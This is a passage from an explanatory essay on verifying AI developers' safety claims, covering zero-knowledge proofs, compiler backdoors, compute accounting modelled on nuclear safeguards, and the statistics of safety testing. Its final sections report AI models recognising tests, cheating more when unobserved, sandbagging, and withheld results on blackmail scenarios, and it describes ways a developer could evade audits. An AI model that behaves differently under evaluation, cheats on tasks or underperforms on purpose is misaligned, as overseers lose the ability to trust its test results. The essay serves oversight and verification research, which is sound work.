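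Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, discusses what this means for agreements to slow AI development. Checking that certain chips only run permitted models could support a complete pause on training, but an agreement that allowed limited training would require verifying the training itself. Lui does not dismiss work on the easier problem of verifying inference, but warns against putting most of the field's effort into it.

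### What each method takes on trust

Neither method removes the trusted base, but a zero-knowledge proof has a much smaller one:

| | Secure hardware | Zero-knowledge proof |
|---|---|---|
| Chip maker | Must have designed a secure chip and kept its signing keys safe | Matters only for the computer that checks the proof |
| Physical custody | Whoever holds the server must not extract its keys | Matters for keeping the weights secret, not for soundness |
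| Software and compiler | Everything that runs in the enclave | The program that checks the proof |
| Cryptography | Signatures, encryption and hash functions | For FlashProve, hash functions and the mathematical proof that the method is sound |

A zero-knowledge proof also lets the user choose most of what she has to trust, because she can check the proof on her own computer with a program she picked. A bug in the developer's proving software might leak the weights or cause an honest proof to fail, but it cannot make her accept a false statement if her own program is correct.

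FlashProve takes unusual care over that program. It uses Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a mathematical proof, to prove that the method is sound. It also compares a slow checking program written in Lean with a fast one written in C++, and the two agreed on every test proof. But it does not guarantee that the paper, the method described in Lean and the running code all match. Pogorelec reports that someone has to read the Lean statements by hand to find out.

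People write programs in readable source code, which a compiler translates into instructions for the processor. Even if the match were perfect, an auditor who reads the source code would still rely on the compiler to translate it faithfully. Ken Thompson, co-creator of the Unix operating system, described this problem in his 1984 lecture *Reflections on Trusting Trust*.

In Thompson's attack, a programmer alters the compiler so that whenever it translates the Unix login program, it adds a secret password that works for every account. Anyone who read the compiler's source code would notice this, so the programmer makes a second change. Whenever the compiler translates *its own* source code, it inserts both changes into the new compiler. The programmer translates the altered source code once and then deletes the changes from it. Every later version of the compiler still contains the trick,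 although it appears in no source code. "You can't trust code that you did not totally create yourself," Thompson concluded. He added that someone could hide the same trick in lower layers, down to the instructions built into the chip.

An attack through a corrupted compiler would work on an enclave. An auditor can read the enclave's public source code, compile it herself and check that the hash of her result matches the one in the attestation. But if she uses the same corrupted compiler as the developer, the hashes will match even though both copies contain the change that the compiler secretly inserted.

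The programmer David A. Wheeler later developed a partial defence. The auditor compiles the suspect compiler's source code with a second, unrelated compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If this gives exactly the same file as the suspect compiler produces from its own source code, any hidden change must be in both compilers. FlashProve's two checking programs offer similar protection, though somebody still has to compile them and run them on a chip. The auditor must always trust something, but she can rely on things further from the developer's control. To fake the example test in Thompson's way, a developer would have to corrupt tools that thousands of unrelated companies use, without any of them catching it.

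### Weaknesses in current cryptography

Both methods also depend on cryptography that nobody has proved unbreakable. On 5 December 2026, in a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) announced that researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in "some of the cryptography that protects the internet" while testing unreleased models. The companies said that the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics, that there was no immediate threat to the public, and that the findings did not affect the US government's post-quantum standards, which cover newer cryptography designed to withstand quantum computers. They are keeping their methods secret.

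According to CyberScoop's *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (2026), neither the companies nor the US government has said which standards the findings affect, or whether they break those standards or only weaken them, so few people can say what the discovery means for attestation. Chip makers generally sign attestations with elliptic-curve cryptography, which is not one of the post-quantum standards. Schnabl and colleagues also used it in their prototype to exchange encryption keys. If the weaknesses were in elliptic curves and led to a practical attack, an attacker could forge attestations without physical access to a chip and decrypt any weights intercepted on their way to an enclave. Schnabl and colleagues note that a real system could use post-quantum methods instead.

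FlashProve looks safer because it relies on hash functions, which Anthropic says give it post-quantum security. Some of the US post-quantum standards are built from common hash functions such as SHA-2. If the findings really don't affect those standards, they probably don't affect these hash functions either, or the tamper-evident logs that use SHA-256. This inference rests on a short statement that outsiders cannot check, and it does not cover less common hash functions that a proof system might use.

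Existing attestations keep some value even if someone learns to forge new ones. If a developer posted an attestation to a public log in March 2026, and outsiders kept copies of the log's root hash, a forger in 2028 could not pass off a new attestation as an old one. Secrecy is harder to protect, because nobody can take back a file that an attacker has already copied. Switching to newer methods also brings uncertainty. CyberScoop reports that Anthropic published theoretical weaknesses in two post-quantum algorithms, though none serious enough to stop people from using them.

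### Proving the wrong thing

*Don't Trust the Process* (Paris, Moon and Guo, 2026) argues that even if all the hardware and mathematics work as intended, the proofs may fail to verify what people care about. Researchers have to make simplifying assumptions to turn a governance problem into one that a computer can check, and according to the paper, the field shares a set of assumptions that it has hardly examined. The paper argues that existing methods therefore contain systematic fallacies, which leave loopholes for dishonest developers, and that people end up trusting the verification process when they should not.

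*Attestable Audits* offers a possible example. Its enclave could hold only a compressed model, so the design lets a developer test a compressed copy and serve the full model. The enclave attests that the copy was made from the full model, and users of the full model see the copy's test result, but nothing shows that the two behave alike. In the prototype, the compressed model answered 51.4 per cent of questions correctly on a standard knowledge test, while the uncompressed model, which also had a different input length limit, answered 58.9 per cent. Compression might reduce a model's hacking skill in the same way. Every signature would still be valid, but part 2 of the example claim would be false because the model in service was not the one tested.

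Proofs also tend to cover the weights but not the surrounding software. A developer could add a new hacking tool to that software the day after the test and still truthfully prove that the tested weights produced every reply.

Brundage and colleagues warned in 2020 that verifiable claims are not enough to make developers behave responsibly, and that the easier a claim is to verify, the less general it tends to be. A proof can settle the claim "The weights behind *c* failed all 200 attempts," but not the claim "This model is safe." A narrow proof is still useful if readers interpret it narrowly, because it rules out a kind of cheating that would otherwise be easy. The remaining loopholes already existed when outsiders had only the developer's word.

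This answers the charge that the proofs are useless, but not the charge that they mislead. Most people will see a label such as "cryptographically verified" and never read the statement that was proved. Neither side has much evidence on whether this does more harm than the proofs do good. In the meantime, developers could commit to the whole system they tested, including its instructions, tools and filters, and publish a plain account of what each proof leaves out. Paris and her co-authors also want to keep verification, and they call for a more interdisciplinary approach that combines technical and non-technical checks.

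The developer chooses which machines its proofs cover, so the proofs alone leave a loophole. *Make Powerful Machines Verifiable* points out that the verifier also has to know where the AI hardware is and where the secret data comes from.

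## Checking for what was never declared

Auditors cannot use logs or proofs to settle part 3 of the example claim, that the developer did not leave out a more dangerous system. An undeclared system could be on any computer in the world, and an auditor who searches ninety-nine data centres learns little about the hundredth.

An auditor can find evidence that nothing was hidden if hidden activity would have used up something she can measure. Suppose a man borrows his aunt's car and lists trips that add up to 200 kilometres. If the odometer has gone up by 300, his aunt can be sure he left something out, even without knowing where he went. If it has gone up by 200, he probably made no other trips in that car, though he might have tampered with the odometer or exaggerated the length of the trips he listed. He could also have borrowed another car. Nuclear inspectors have faced all of these problems.

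### How inspectors account for nuclear material

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, nearly every country without nuclear weapons has promised not to acquire them and must let the IAEA check its nuclear material. Inspectors rely mainly on material accountancy, which resembles checking a shop's stock against its books. For each part of a plant, they calculate

MUF = (*B* + *I* − *R*) − *E*

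Here *B* is the amount of material at the start of the period, *I* is what came in, *R* is what went out, and *E* is what the inspectors measure at the end. The European Nuclear Society's entry *material unaccounted for* defines MUF as the difference between the real inventory and the stock in the account books. If a plant starts with 400 kilograms of plutonium, receives 100 and ships 150, its books should show 350. If inspectors measure 349, one kilogram is unaccounted for. This doesn't necessarily mean that someone stole it, because measurements are imprecise and some material sticks to the inside of pipes.

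The IAEA judges how much missing material matters by a "significant quantity", the approximate amount with which it cannot rule out someone making a nuclear bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium, 25 kilograms of uranium-235 for highly enriched uranium, and 75 kilograms of uranium-235 for less enriched uranium, the threshold in the earlier fuel assembly example. *The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"* (Moore, 2025) quotes the common reading of the term as enough for one bomb like the one dropped on Nagasaki.

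A paper published by the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center argues that the significant quantities for plutonium and highly enriched uranium should be about eight times smaller, which would put plutonium at 1 kilogram. But even a loss of the official amount, 8 kilograms, can be hard to detect by measurement. A plant that processes 8,000 kilograms of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1 per cent could be wrong by 80 kilograms, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore also use seals and cameras to detect anyone removing material.

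All of this concerns material that a country has declared. Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors regularly visited the Tuwaitha nuclear centre near Baghdad and found the declared material where Iraq said it was. These routine visits covered only agreed parts of declared sites. Meanwhile, Iraq employed thousands of people in a secret weapons programme, some of them in other buildings at Tuwaitha.

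After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the UN Security Council ordered it to disclose its nuclear work and gave inspectors the right to go almost anywhere. Iraq at first hid its efforts to enrich uranium. A defector described an enrichment method that relied on huge electromagnets. The United States had used the method in the Second World War, and most experts considered it obsolete. In June 1991, inspectors caught up with a convoy carrying the equipment and photographed it while Iraqi soldiers fired warning shots. Iraq admitted the enrichment programme the next month. In September, inspectors found documents about the design of a weapon. When the inspectors refused to give them back, Iraqi guards held the inspectors in a Baghdad car park for four days.

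Before the war, inspectors counted accurately when they checked Iraq's declaration, which was mostly correct about the material it listed. They learned how much it omitted only after Iraq lost the war, a defector came forward and they gained nearly unlimited access.

### The Additional Protocol

In its safeguards glossary, the IAEA (2022) lists three things it tries to detect in countries with comprehensive agreements. A country might divert declared material. It might misuse a declared site, for instance by using a declared reactor to turn undeclared uranium into plutonium. Or it might have undeclared material or activities elsewhere on its territory. The standard agreement already covers all three, since it applies to everything a country *should* declare, but in Iraq the inspectors lacked the information and access to look for the third.

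The Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved as a model in 1997, was the main remedy. A country that accepts it must report on much more of its nuclear industry, including uranium mines, research that uses no nuclear material, and factories that make specialised equipment. Inspectors may visit more places, usually with 24 hours' notice and sometimes with only two. They can also wipe surfaces with cloths, which laboratories check for microscopic particles of uranium or plutonium. These particles are very hard to clean away, and they show whether somebody enriched uranium there.

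The wording of the IAEA's conclusions depends on how much it was able to check. For some countries, it concludes that "all nuclear material remained in peaceful activities". For others, it concludes this only about *declared* material. The IAEA explains that it is still evaluating whether these countries have anything undeclared. According to the European Union's *EU Statement on Agenda item 5(c)* (2026), 75 countries have the broader conclusion, while 63 that have accepted the protocol are still waiting for it. Even the broader conclusion is not a guarantee, since the IAEA acknowledges in its glossary that absolute assurance is impossible.

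Iran illustrates both the strength of this approach and its dependence on access. The IAEA found man-made uranium particles at three undeclared Iranian locations that it visited in 2019 and 2020. The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) linked two of these locations and a fourth to an undeclared nuclear programme that had lasted until the early 2000s. The evidence survived for more than a decade after the programme ended, but inspectors did not obtain it until they visited the sites.

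Then the inspectors lost access. Israel and the United States attacked Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and in February 2026 Iran told the IAEA (2026) that normal safeguards had become "legally untenable and materially impracticable". The Institute for Science and International Security (2026) reports that the agency stopped verification in Iran after 28 February, when a second round of attacks began. The European Union notes that the agency could draw no conclusion for 2025, even about material that Iran had previously declared at several of its facilities.

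### Compute accounting

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) adapts the IAEA's approach to AI and divides the search for undeclared work in two. A verifier has to show that known data centres did no large undeclared work, and that nobody has a large hidden data centre. A developer that wants to cheat will try to evade whichever check is weaker, so excellent monitoring of known data centres achieves little if hiding another one is easy.

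For known data centres, the equivalent of material accountancy is compute accounting. The verifier estimates how much computation the chips did and subtracts the declared work. The total is

*C* = *N* × *r* × *t* × *u*

where *N* is the number of chips, *r* is the most operations that each can perform per second, *t* is the time in seconds, and *u* is the utilisation, the share of that maximum that the chips actually achieve. Suppose a developer has 100,000 chips that can each perform 10¹⁵ operations per second, and runs them for a year (about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds) at 40 per cent utilisation:

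10⁵ × 10¹⁵ × 3.15 × 10⁷ × 0.4 ≈ 1.3 × 10²⁷

The auditor adds up the operations in every declared training run, experiment and reply to a user. If these declared operations come to 92 per cent of the total, the unexplained 8 per cent is about 10²⁶ operations, which the developer could have used to train an undeclared frontier model. California's SB 53 applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, so that figure works somewhat like a significant quantity.

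The hard part is measuring *u*. Baker and colleagues report that utilisation ranges from below 1 per cent to around 90 per cent, depending on the task, the chips and the skill of the programmers, and that outsiders have no simple way to work it out. If the auditor in the example believes the chips ran at 40 per cent when they really ran at 43.2 per cent, she misses 10²⁶ operations, enough for a frontier training run. Similarly, a 1 per cent error could hide ten bombs' worth of plutonium in a large plant.

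One response is for the auditor to assume that the developer did its declared work as efficiently as anyone could, and to ask it to explain the remaining chip-hours. This leaves little room for cheating but can make an honest developer look guilty. If its engineers achieve 40 per cent efficiency and the auditor assumes 50 per cent, a fifth of its chip-hours will seem unexplained. Baker and colleagues suggest that the auditor could help such a developer become more efficient. She could also attach power meters to the chips and compare their electricity use over time with the pattern that the declared work should produce, although a developer might learn to imitate the expected pattern.

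The auditor also has to check that the declared work is real. A developer could pad its programs with useless operations or record secret training as replies to customers. Rerunning a random sample of the declared work, as described earlier for audit trails, would make either deception riskier for the developer.

A more basic limit is that compute accounting works only for large projects. Baker and colleagues restrict their proposals to work that occupies thousands of advanced chips for months, and acknowledge that smaller uses of a frontier model might also be dangerous. A developer could remove its declared model's safeguards and train it further on hacking. If this took 10²⁴ operations, it would use less than 0.1 per cent of the year's total in the example, far too little to notice. Compute accounting can therefore give an auditor reason to believe that the developer did not secretly train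 another frontier model from scratch, but almost no reason to believe that there is no more dangerous version of the declared one, although part 3 requires both.

### Is AI harder to track than uranium?

Copying a model leaves the original unchanged, whereas taking plutonium from a store reduces the amount left. Inspectors therefore cannot detect copied models by checking an inventory, which is one reason to count chips instead. However, chips have many legitimate uses, and the same chip can be used to answer customers' questions in the morning and train a secret model in the afternoon.

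Better algorithms also reduce the computation needed for a given level of ability, whereas the amount of plutonium needed for a bomb stays roughly the same. If the computation needed halved every year, a training run that took 10²⁶ operations would take 1.25 × 10²⁵ after three years. That is 1 per cent of the annual total in the example instead of 8 per cent, so the auditor's measurements would have to be eight times more precise to detect it. Developers are also getting better at spreading a training run over several sites. Scher and Thiergart warn that verifiers may have to monitor even data centres with around 5,000 chips, because several could be used together.

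Other features make AI easier to track than plutonium. Scher and Thiergart note that fewer than twenty factories make the most advanced chips, so a verifier could register new chips as they leave. Each chip is a single object with an identity number, whereas much of the plutonium in a processing plant is dissolved in liquid. The verifier can also repeat a computation to check whether it gives the same result. Chips become uncompetitive within years, while plutonium remains usable in weapons for much longer than any inspection agency is likely to exist.

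A frontier training run is also expensive. The hidden run in the example would use 8,000 chips for a year, or about 70 million chip-hours. At $2 an hour, a rental price that Baker and colleagues use for Nvidia's H100 chip, it would cost about $140 million. Financial auditors could look for that spending, and if the developer rents its chips, the cloud company will have billing records too. A court can order both companies to produce their records, but it can't easily order a government to do the same.

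This last difference matters because both studies mainly consider agreements between countries, where the cheater might be a state with billions of dollars and its own intelligence service. An auditor of a single company usually has an easier job, unless the company's government is helping it cheat.

### Looking for hidden data centres

Compute accounting can't cover a data centre that the auditor doesn't know about. To find one, Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, because the world has tens of thousands of data centres and only a small fraction hold AI chips. Every owner would report its chips to a registry and update the entry after each sale. Inspectors would then check for a random sample of the registered chips, using the same kind of sampling formula as for records, and ask where any missing chips went. But owners already have millions of chips whose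 sales nobody tracked, and the registry would be incomplete until these were found.

Electricity use is another clue. If each chip and its cooling need 1.4 kilowatts, 8,000 chips draw about 11 megawatts, roughly as much as 9,000 American homes. A grid operator would notice this, but it would prove little because many factories and ordinary data centres use as much. Satellite images can show construction and cooling equipment, but they cannot reliably distinguish AI data centres from other kinds. Scher and Thiergart think searching for buildings may work for sites with more than 50,000 chips, over six times as many as the hidden run requires.

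Network equipment can help in data centres the verifier already knows about. Chips that train a model together usually exchange huge amounts of data, while a model answering questions in text needs to send out very little. Scher and Thiergart propose dividing the chips into groups of, say, 128 and limiting the connections between groups, so that the chips can serve users but cannot efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check the cables and install cameras without seeing the developer's code. However, the limits might also block legitimate work with images and video, and new training methods might need less communication.

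Short-notice inspections work well for counting chips, since nobody can remove thousands in two hours without attracting attention, but they work badly for finding out what the chips were doing. Iraq needed trucks to move its magnets, whereas an engineer can stop a training run and delete the files before inspectors arrive. Chips also carry no equivalent of uranium particles to reveal their past use, unless the verifier has already installed meters or tamper-evident logs.

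### Employees and whistleblowers

The best evidence about a small hidden project may come from the people who worked on it. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models, according to Baker and colleagues' count. If *k* people know about a violation and each has an independent chance *q* of reporting it, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − (1 − *q*)^*k*

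If 287 people know about a violation and each has a 1 per cent chance of talking, the chance that at least one talks is 94 per cent. If only 20 people know, it falls to 18 per cent. For a deliberate violation it could be lower still, because managers would choose the 20 people least likely to talk.

Baker and colleagues describe a scheme to make reporting safer. The developer would regularly send relevant employees to a building that the verifier guards. Everyone would stay for the same length of time, so the developer could not tell who had reported something. On a supervised computer, each employee would read the developer's declaration about her work and say whether it was true. An engineer who did not know that her company was cheating could expose a false declaration by reporting that her project had used twice as many chips as the company said. Rewards would encourage reports but also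 false accusations, so the verifier might pay only for reports it could confirm independently.

Interviews can also catch people who never meant to report anything. If an auditor separately asks ten engineers which models they used last month, the engineers will find it hard to keep a false story consistent, though a loyal, well-prepared group might manage it. These checks also become weaker as AI takes over more of the research, because fewer people need to know about a violation. Baker and colleagues suggest training AI agents to refuse to help with violations and to report them, but point out that the developer could remove this training. However, someone would have to remove it, and that person could disclose what they had done.

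### What is ready to use

Scher and Thiergart estimate how feasible each check is and how long it would take to prepare, assuming that governments strongly support it:

| Check | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Registry of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
| Inspectors counting and identifying chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year |
| Joint monitoring of data centre entrances | High | Under 2 years |
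| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Chips that reveal their location by how fast they answer a signal | High | 2–4 years |

Baker and colleagues, writing in July 2025, also thought that whistleblower schemes and interviews could start soonest. They expected that a determined cheat could get around security features in chips and monitoring devices attached to chips until researchers made substantial progress.

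The news since then is mixed. In December 2025, Nvidia confirmed that it was building software that could help show where its chips are, but customers can choose whether to install it, and an owner with something to hide would not. The TEE.fail attack on secure hardware in October 2025 supported Baker and colleagues' doubts about chip security features. FlashProve greatly reduces the resources needed to prove that a declared model produced a reply, but it doesn't help find undeclared models. Anthropic's proposal to give outside teams the same access as employees might do more for part 3 than any of these, since people who attend meetings and see how teams allocate chips have a fair chance of hearing about a secret project.

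Brundage and colleagues want auditors to interview staff and see how a company divides its computing power among projects. But in January 2026 they judged that the two highest grades of audit, including the one meant to rule out serious deception, were not yet feasible.

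## What passing a test establishes

Suppose an auditor has confirmed that the developer gave its model 200 attempts to break into a practice network, that the log is complete, and that every attempt failed. She still has to decide whether the test measured the ability to carry out dangerous cyberattacks, which is part 4 of the example claim. Two hundred attempts may be too few to reveal something the model rarely does. The model may also behave differently in a test than it does elsewhere, in which case more attempts won't help.

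### The rule of three

Engineers call the event they want to prevent a failure, so a failure here is a successful break-in. Let *p* be the chance of a failure on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance that *n* attempts in a row are clean is (1 − *p*)^*n*. The auditor wants the largest *p* that could plausibly have produced her clean result. If she draws the line at a 5 per cent chance, she solves

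(1 − *p*)^*n* = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives *n* × ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*

When a test produces no failures, statisticians use the rule of three to estimate an upper limit on the failure rate by dividing three by the number of attempts. For 200 clean attempts, the limit is 1.5 per cent. If the true rate were higher, fewer than one such test in twenty would have come out clean, so the auditor can say with 95 per cent confidence that the model breaks less than 1.5 per cent of the time. At a rate of 1.5 per cent, criminals who made 10,000 attempts on similar networks would still succeed about 150 times.

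The number of clean trials needed rises quickly as the acceptable failure rate falls:

| Claim, with 95 per cent confidence | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|
| The model breaks in on fewer than 1 in 100 attempts | 300 attempts |
| A chatbot fails in fewer than 1 in 10 million conversations | 30 million conversations |
| Self-driving cars kill no more people per mile than human drivers | 275 million miles |
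| An aircraft system fails less than once in a billion hours | 3 billion hours |

The last row is aviation's usual target for critical systems, 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that even at this rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would have about a 10 per cent chance of at least one such failure in any one critical system over 30 years, and each aircraft has many such systems. But flying day and night, one aircraft would need about 340,000 years to fly 3 billion hours, and 10,000 aircraft would need 34 years.

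In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, a NASA paper also from 1993, Butler and Finelli used a target ten times stricter, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour flight. They calculated that a tester would wait an average of 1.14 million years to see a single failure with one copy of the system, or 114 years with 10,000 copies. They added that such systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

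Butler and Finelli also considered whether engineers could reach the target failure rate faster by fixing each bug as they found it. Using data from an experiment with six programs, they projected how far the failure rate would fall with each repair. For one program, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years. Repairs bring diminishing returns because the bugs that cause frequent failures show up first. Littlewood and Strigini cite data from some large systems in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in 5,000 years of running.

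*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies the same calculation to self-driving cars. Human drivers in the United States caused 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at an average of 25 miles an hour would need about 12.5 years to cover the 275 million miles in the table, and that distance is enough only if nobody dies. Measuring the death rate to within 20 per cent would take 8.8 billion miles, which the same fleet would need 400 years to drive, with about 96 deaths at the human rate. Google's test fleet had driven about 1.3 million miles at the time. Its successor, Waymo, passed 100 million driverless miles in 2025, but mostly while carrying passengers, so much of the evidence was gathered after release.

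AI developers have an advantage over carmakers, because a computer can run thousands of short conversations at once. Say a developer wants to show that its chatbot gives dangerous medical advice in fewer than 1 in 10 million conversations. If each test conversation costs one cent, 30 million cost $300,000, which a frontier developer can easily afford. Butler and Finelli allowed that testing can demonstrate extreme reliability when each trial takes far less time in the test than in use.

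Somebody also has to judge all 30 million replies. As with logs, an AI grader that recognises only half of the dangerous ones doubles the number of conversations needed. With 60 million conversations, one false alarm per thousand harmless replies would leave people with 60,000 replies to read. Running this many trials would also be too expensive for long tasks. If one serious attempt at a cyberattack takes $100 of computing, 30 million attempts cost $3 billion.

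### What earlier evidence can add

Nobody judges a new aircraft by its test flights alone. Engineers already know a good deal about the design and its predecessors, and Littlewood and Strigini worked out how much this knowledge can contribute. In the simplest version of their formula, a system has run for *t*₀ hours without failing, and earlier evidence is worth another *b* hours of clean running. The chance that it runs for a further *t* hours without failing is

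(*b* + *t*₀) / (*b* + *t*₀ + *t*)

With no earlier evidence, *b* is zero, and software that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has a 50 per cent chance of lasting another 1,000. For the same chance of lasting another million hours after a 1,000-hour test, it would need earlier evidence worth 999,000 hours, so almost all of the confidence would come from what people believed before the test.

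A developer's safety record gives only limited assurance about its next model. If all *n* products of a method have been safe so far, and nothing else is known, the chance that the next one is safe is (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2). After ten safe models, that is 11/12, or about 92 per cent, which leaves a risk far greater than one in a billion. The formula also assumes that the next model resembles the last ten. Littlewood and Strigini knew of no convincing way to measure how similar two pieces of software are, and developers usually release a new frontier model because it can do things the old ones couldn't.

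Engineers in other fields can test under harsher conditions than they expect in use. A bridge that has held 100 tonnes will almost certainly hold 50. Passing a harder test doesn't give the same assurance for software, because software fails on specific, unusual combinations of events rather than under a heavier load. A chatbot that has withstood a thousand ingenious attacks may still fail against a clumsy one that nobody tried.

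Any change to the software also weakens the evidence from earlier tests. Littlewood and Strigini note that there is no limit to how much worse a bad repair can make a program, and that running the repaired version for a long time seems to be the only way to rule this out. A developer that retrains its model after 20 million clean conversations therefore can't simply count them towards the 30 million.

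Safety engineers have largely accepted these limits. According to *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*, the international standard IEC 61508 highly recommends statistical testing for the most critical software, with the caveat that such testing can hardly ever demonstrate ultra-high reliability. Littlewood and Strigini quote the aviation target as excluding software faults altogether, and they thought this exemption unreasonable when engineers put numbers on every other risk. Other kinds of evidence, such as formal proofs about a design, can fill part of the gap.

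### When a test doesn't resemble use

The rule of three applies only if the trials are a fair sample of the conditions the system will face in use. Littlewood and Strigini stress that a reliability figure describes a product in a particular environment. The same operating system fails much more often at some sites than at others, and they knew of no method for converting a figure from one environment to another.

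Attackers make this problem worse for AI. Suppose one strange sentence switches off a chatbot's safety training. Ordinary users never type it, so a test of 30 million ordinary conversations finds no failures, and the developer truthfully reports a failure rate below 1 in 10 million. Then somebody posts the sentence on a forum, and thousands of people use it the next day. The test result is still correct for ordinary conversations, but it never applied to people who search for weaknesses and share them.

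A system can also be built to behave differently when it is tested, as Volkswagen's diesel cars were. In 2013, the International Council on Clean Transportation, a nonprofit research group, hired engineers at West Virginia University to drive three diesel cars around California and measure their exhaust with portable equipment. A Volkswagen Jetta gave off 15 to 35 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides, which damage people's lungs, and a Volkswagen Passat gave off 5 to 20 times the limit. The third car, a BMW, mostly stayed within it. Yet both Volkswagens passed when the engineers tested them in a California regulator's laboratory.

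Volkswagen blamed technical faults and recalled the cars for a software update. The regulator tested the updated cars and found that they still polluted too much on the road. In September 2015, after American regulators refused to approve its next diesel models, the company admitted that it had programmed the cars to recognise official tests. In a laboratory, a car runs on rollers through a fixed pattern of speeds, and nobody turns the steering wheel. The software turned the pollution controls fully on when it detected these signs. About 11 million cars worldwide had such software. When Volkswagen pleaded guilty to crimes in the United States in 2017, it accepted that an update it had presented in 2014 as an improvement had also made the cars better at recognising tests.

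A thousand more laboratory tests would have produced a thousand more passes. To see why, suppose a system fails with chance *p* when it doesn't recognise a test, never fails when it does, and recognises a share *r* of all tests. Only the unrecognised trials tell the tester anything, so the bound becomes

*p* ≈ 3 / (*n*(1 − *r*))

If a model recognises nine tests in ten, only 20 of 200 clean attempts show how it behaves when it doesn't know it is being tested, and the upper bound on its failure rate in those conditions rises from 1.5 to 15 per cent. Volkswagen's software recognised nearly every official test, so the results gave almost no information about the cars' emissions on the road.

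Regulators responded by making tests harder to recognise. Within a week of accusing Volkswagen, the US Environmental Protection Agency told carmakers that it would add tests under other driving conditions but refused to disclose the details. The European Union made road tests with portable equipment compulsory for new models from September 2017, which it had been planning before the scandal. At first it let cars emit up to 2.1 times the laboratory limit of nitrogen oxides on the road, because road measurements vary more. Since September 2020, the European Commission has been able to test cars already on sale and fine manufacturers up to €30,000 per car.

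### AI models that recognise tests

Many AI models can tell that they are being tested, an ability called evaluation awareness. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) measures how well they do it. The project was run at the research programme LASR Labs, with co-authors from the UK government's AI Security Institute. The team collected 746 records of AI models at work, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They showed each record to a model and asked it up to five questions, such as whether the exchange seemed to serve a real need. Because models respond differently to different wordings, the team chose each model's questions separately.

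Each model's score is the chance that it rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen piece of real use. Guessing would score 0.5, and perfect recognition would score 1. The twelve models scored between 0.76 and 0.89. In each of the three families of closed models, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, the newest model scored highest. The top scorer overall, Claude Opus 4.6, is now several releases old.

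These scores have a few weaknesses. The records of real use came from public sources, which may not resemble a developer's actual traffic. Every model rated conversations written by Claude models as more realistic than others, so the choice of records affects the result. More importantly, Li and colleagues asked the models directly. A model that can identify a test when asked may not do so unprompted, or may do so without changing its behavior.

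Models sometimes say that they suspect a test, but a model that doesn't say so may still suspect one. Anthropic reported in June 2026 that its Sonnet 5 model voiced this suspicion significantly more than earlier models. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports that voiced suspicion was in line with previous models. (Fable and Mythos are the same model with different safeguards.) Anthropic also looked for unvoiced suspicion, using a tool that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary language. In one simulated conversation lasting many months, the model patiently encouraged a dependent user to rely on friends and a therapist. Nobody had mentioned a test, but the tool described the model's internal activity as "a self-contained synthetic conversation being evaluated".

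Anthropic later estimated how often recognising a test shaped its models' choices. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that an AI judge scored transcripts of each model's behavioural tests from 1 to 10, where 6 or more meant that the model had internally treated the situation as a test and that this had shaped a real choice. Claude Mythos 5.2 scored 6 or more in 43 per cent of transcripts, compared with 36 per cent for Opus 5.5, 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1 and 32 per cent for Opus 5. cheema complains that Anthropic gave little or no indication of whether awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without that information, readers can't tell how far to discount the results.

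The West Virginia engineers measured the same cars in the laboratory and on the road. The nearest equivalent for a model is to give it the same task with and without a sign that it is a test. peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, did this with a task that offered a tempting way to cheat. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34 per cent of runs, but in only 7 per cent when the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark measuring agents' behaviour. With the same line, Fable 5.1's rate fell only from 57 to 53 per cent. peralice ran the experiment in a couple of days on one deliberately obvious trap, and calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up, testing Fable 5.2 in a setting that was plainly a test would have underestimated its cheating on this task by a factor of about five.

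Some developers have thrown out results for this reason. In October 2025, Anthropic declined to report full results for Claude Haiku 4.5 on scenarios that tempted it to commit blackmail, attempt murder or frame someone (quoted in Willison, 2025). The model had often said that it recognised the scenarios as tests, so the company did not trust that it would behave the same way in a real emergency.

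### Deliberate underperformance

A model that recognises a test of its abilities might do badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. It would look exactly like a model that lacked the ability. Anthropic's September system card says the company checked for this by having another model grade 500 random transcripts from tests of chemical and biological weapons knowledge and 300 from cybersecurity tests for signs of sandbagging. No transcript scored above 1 on the ten-point scale.

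By the rule of three, 300 clean transcripts mean that fewer than 1 per cent of the cybersecurity runs contained sandbagging, provided that the grader would have detected it. Anthropic calls the check lightweight. The grader read only what the model wrote, so it might have missed a model that chose a worse approach without giving a reason. Even a rate below 1 per cent could matter, because a model could hide a dangerous ability by holding back on just the few hardest tasks.

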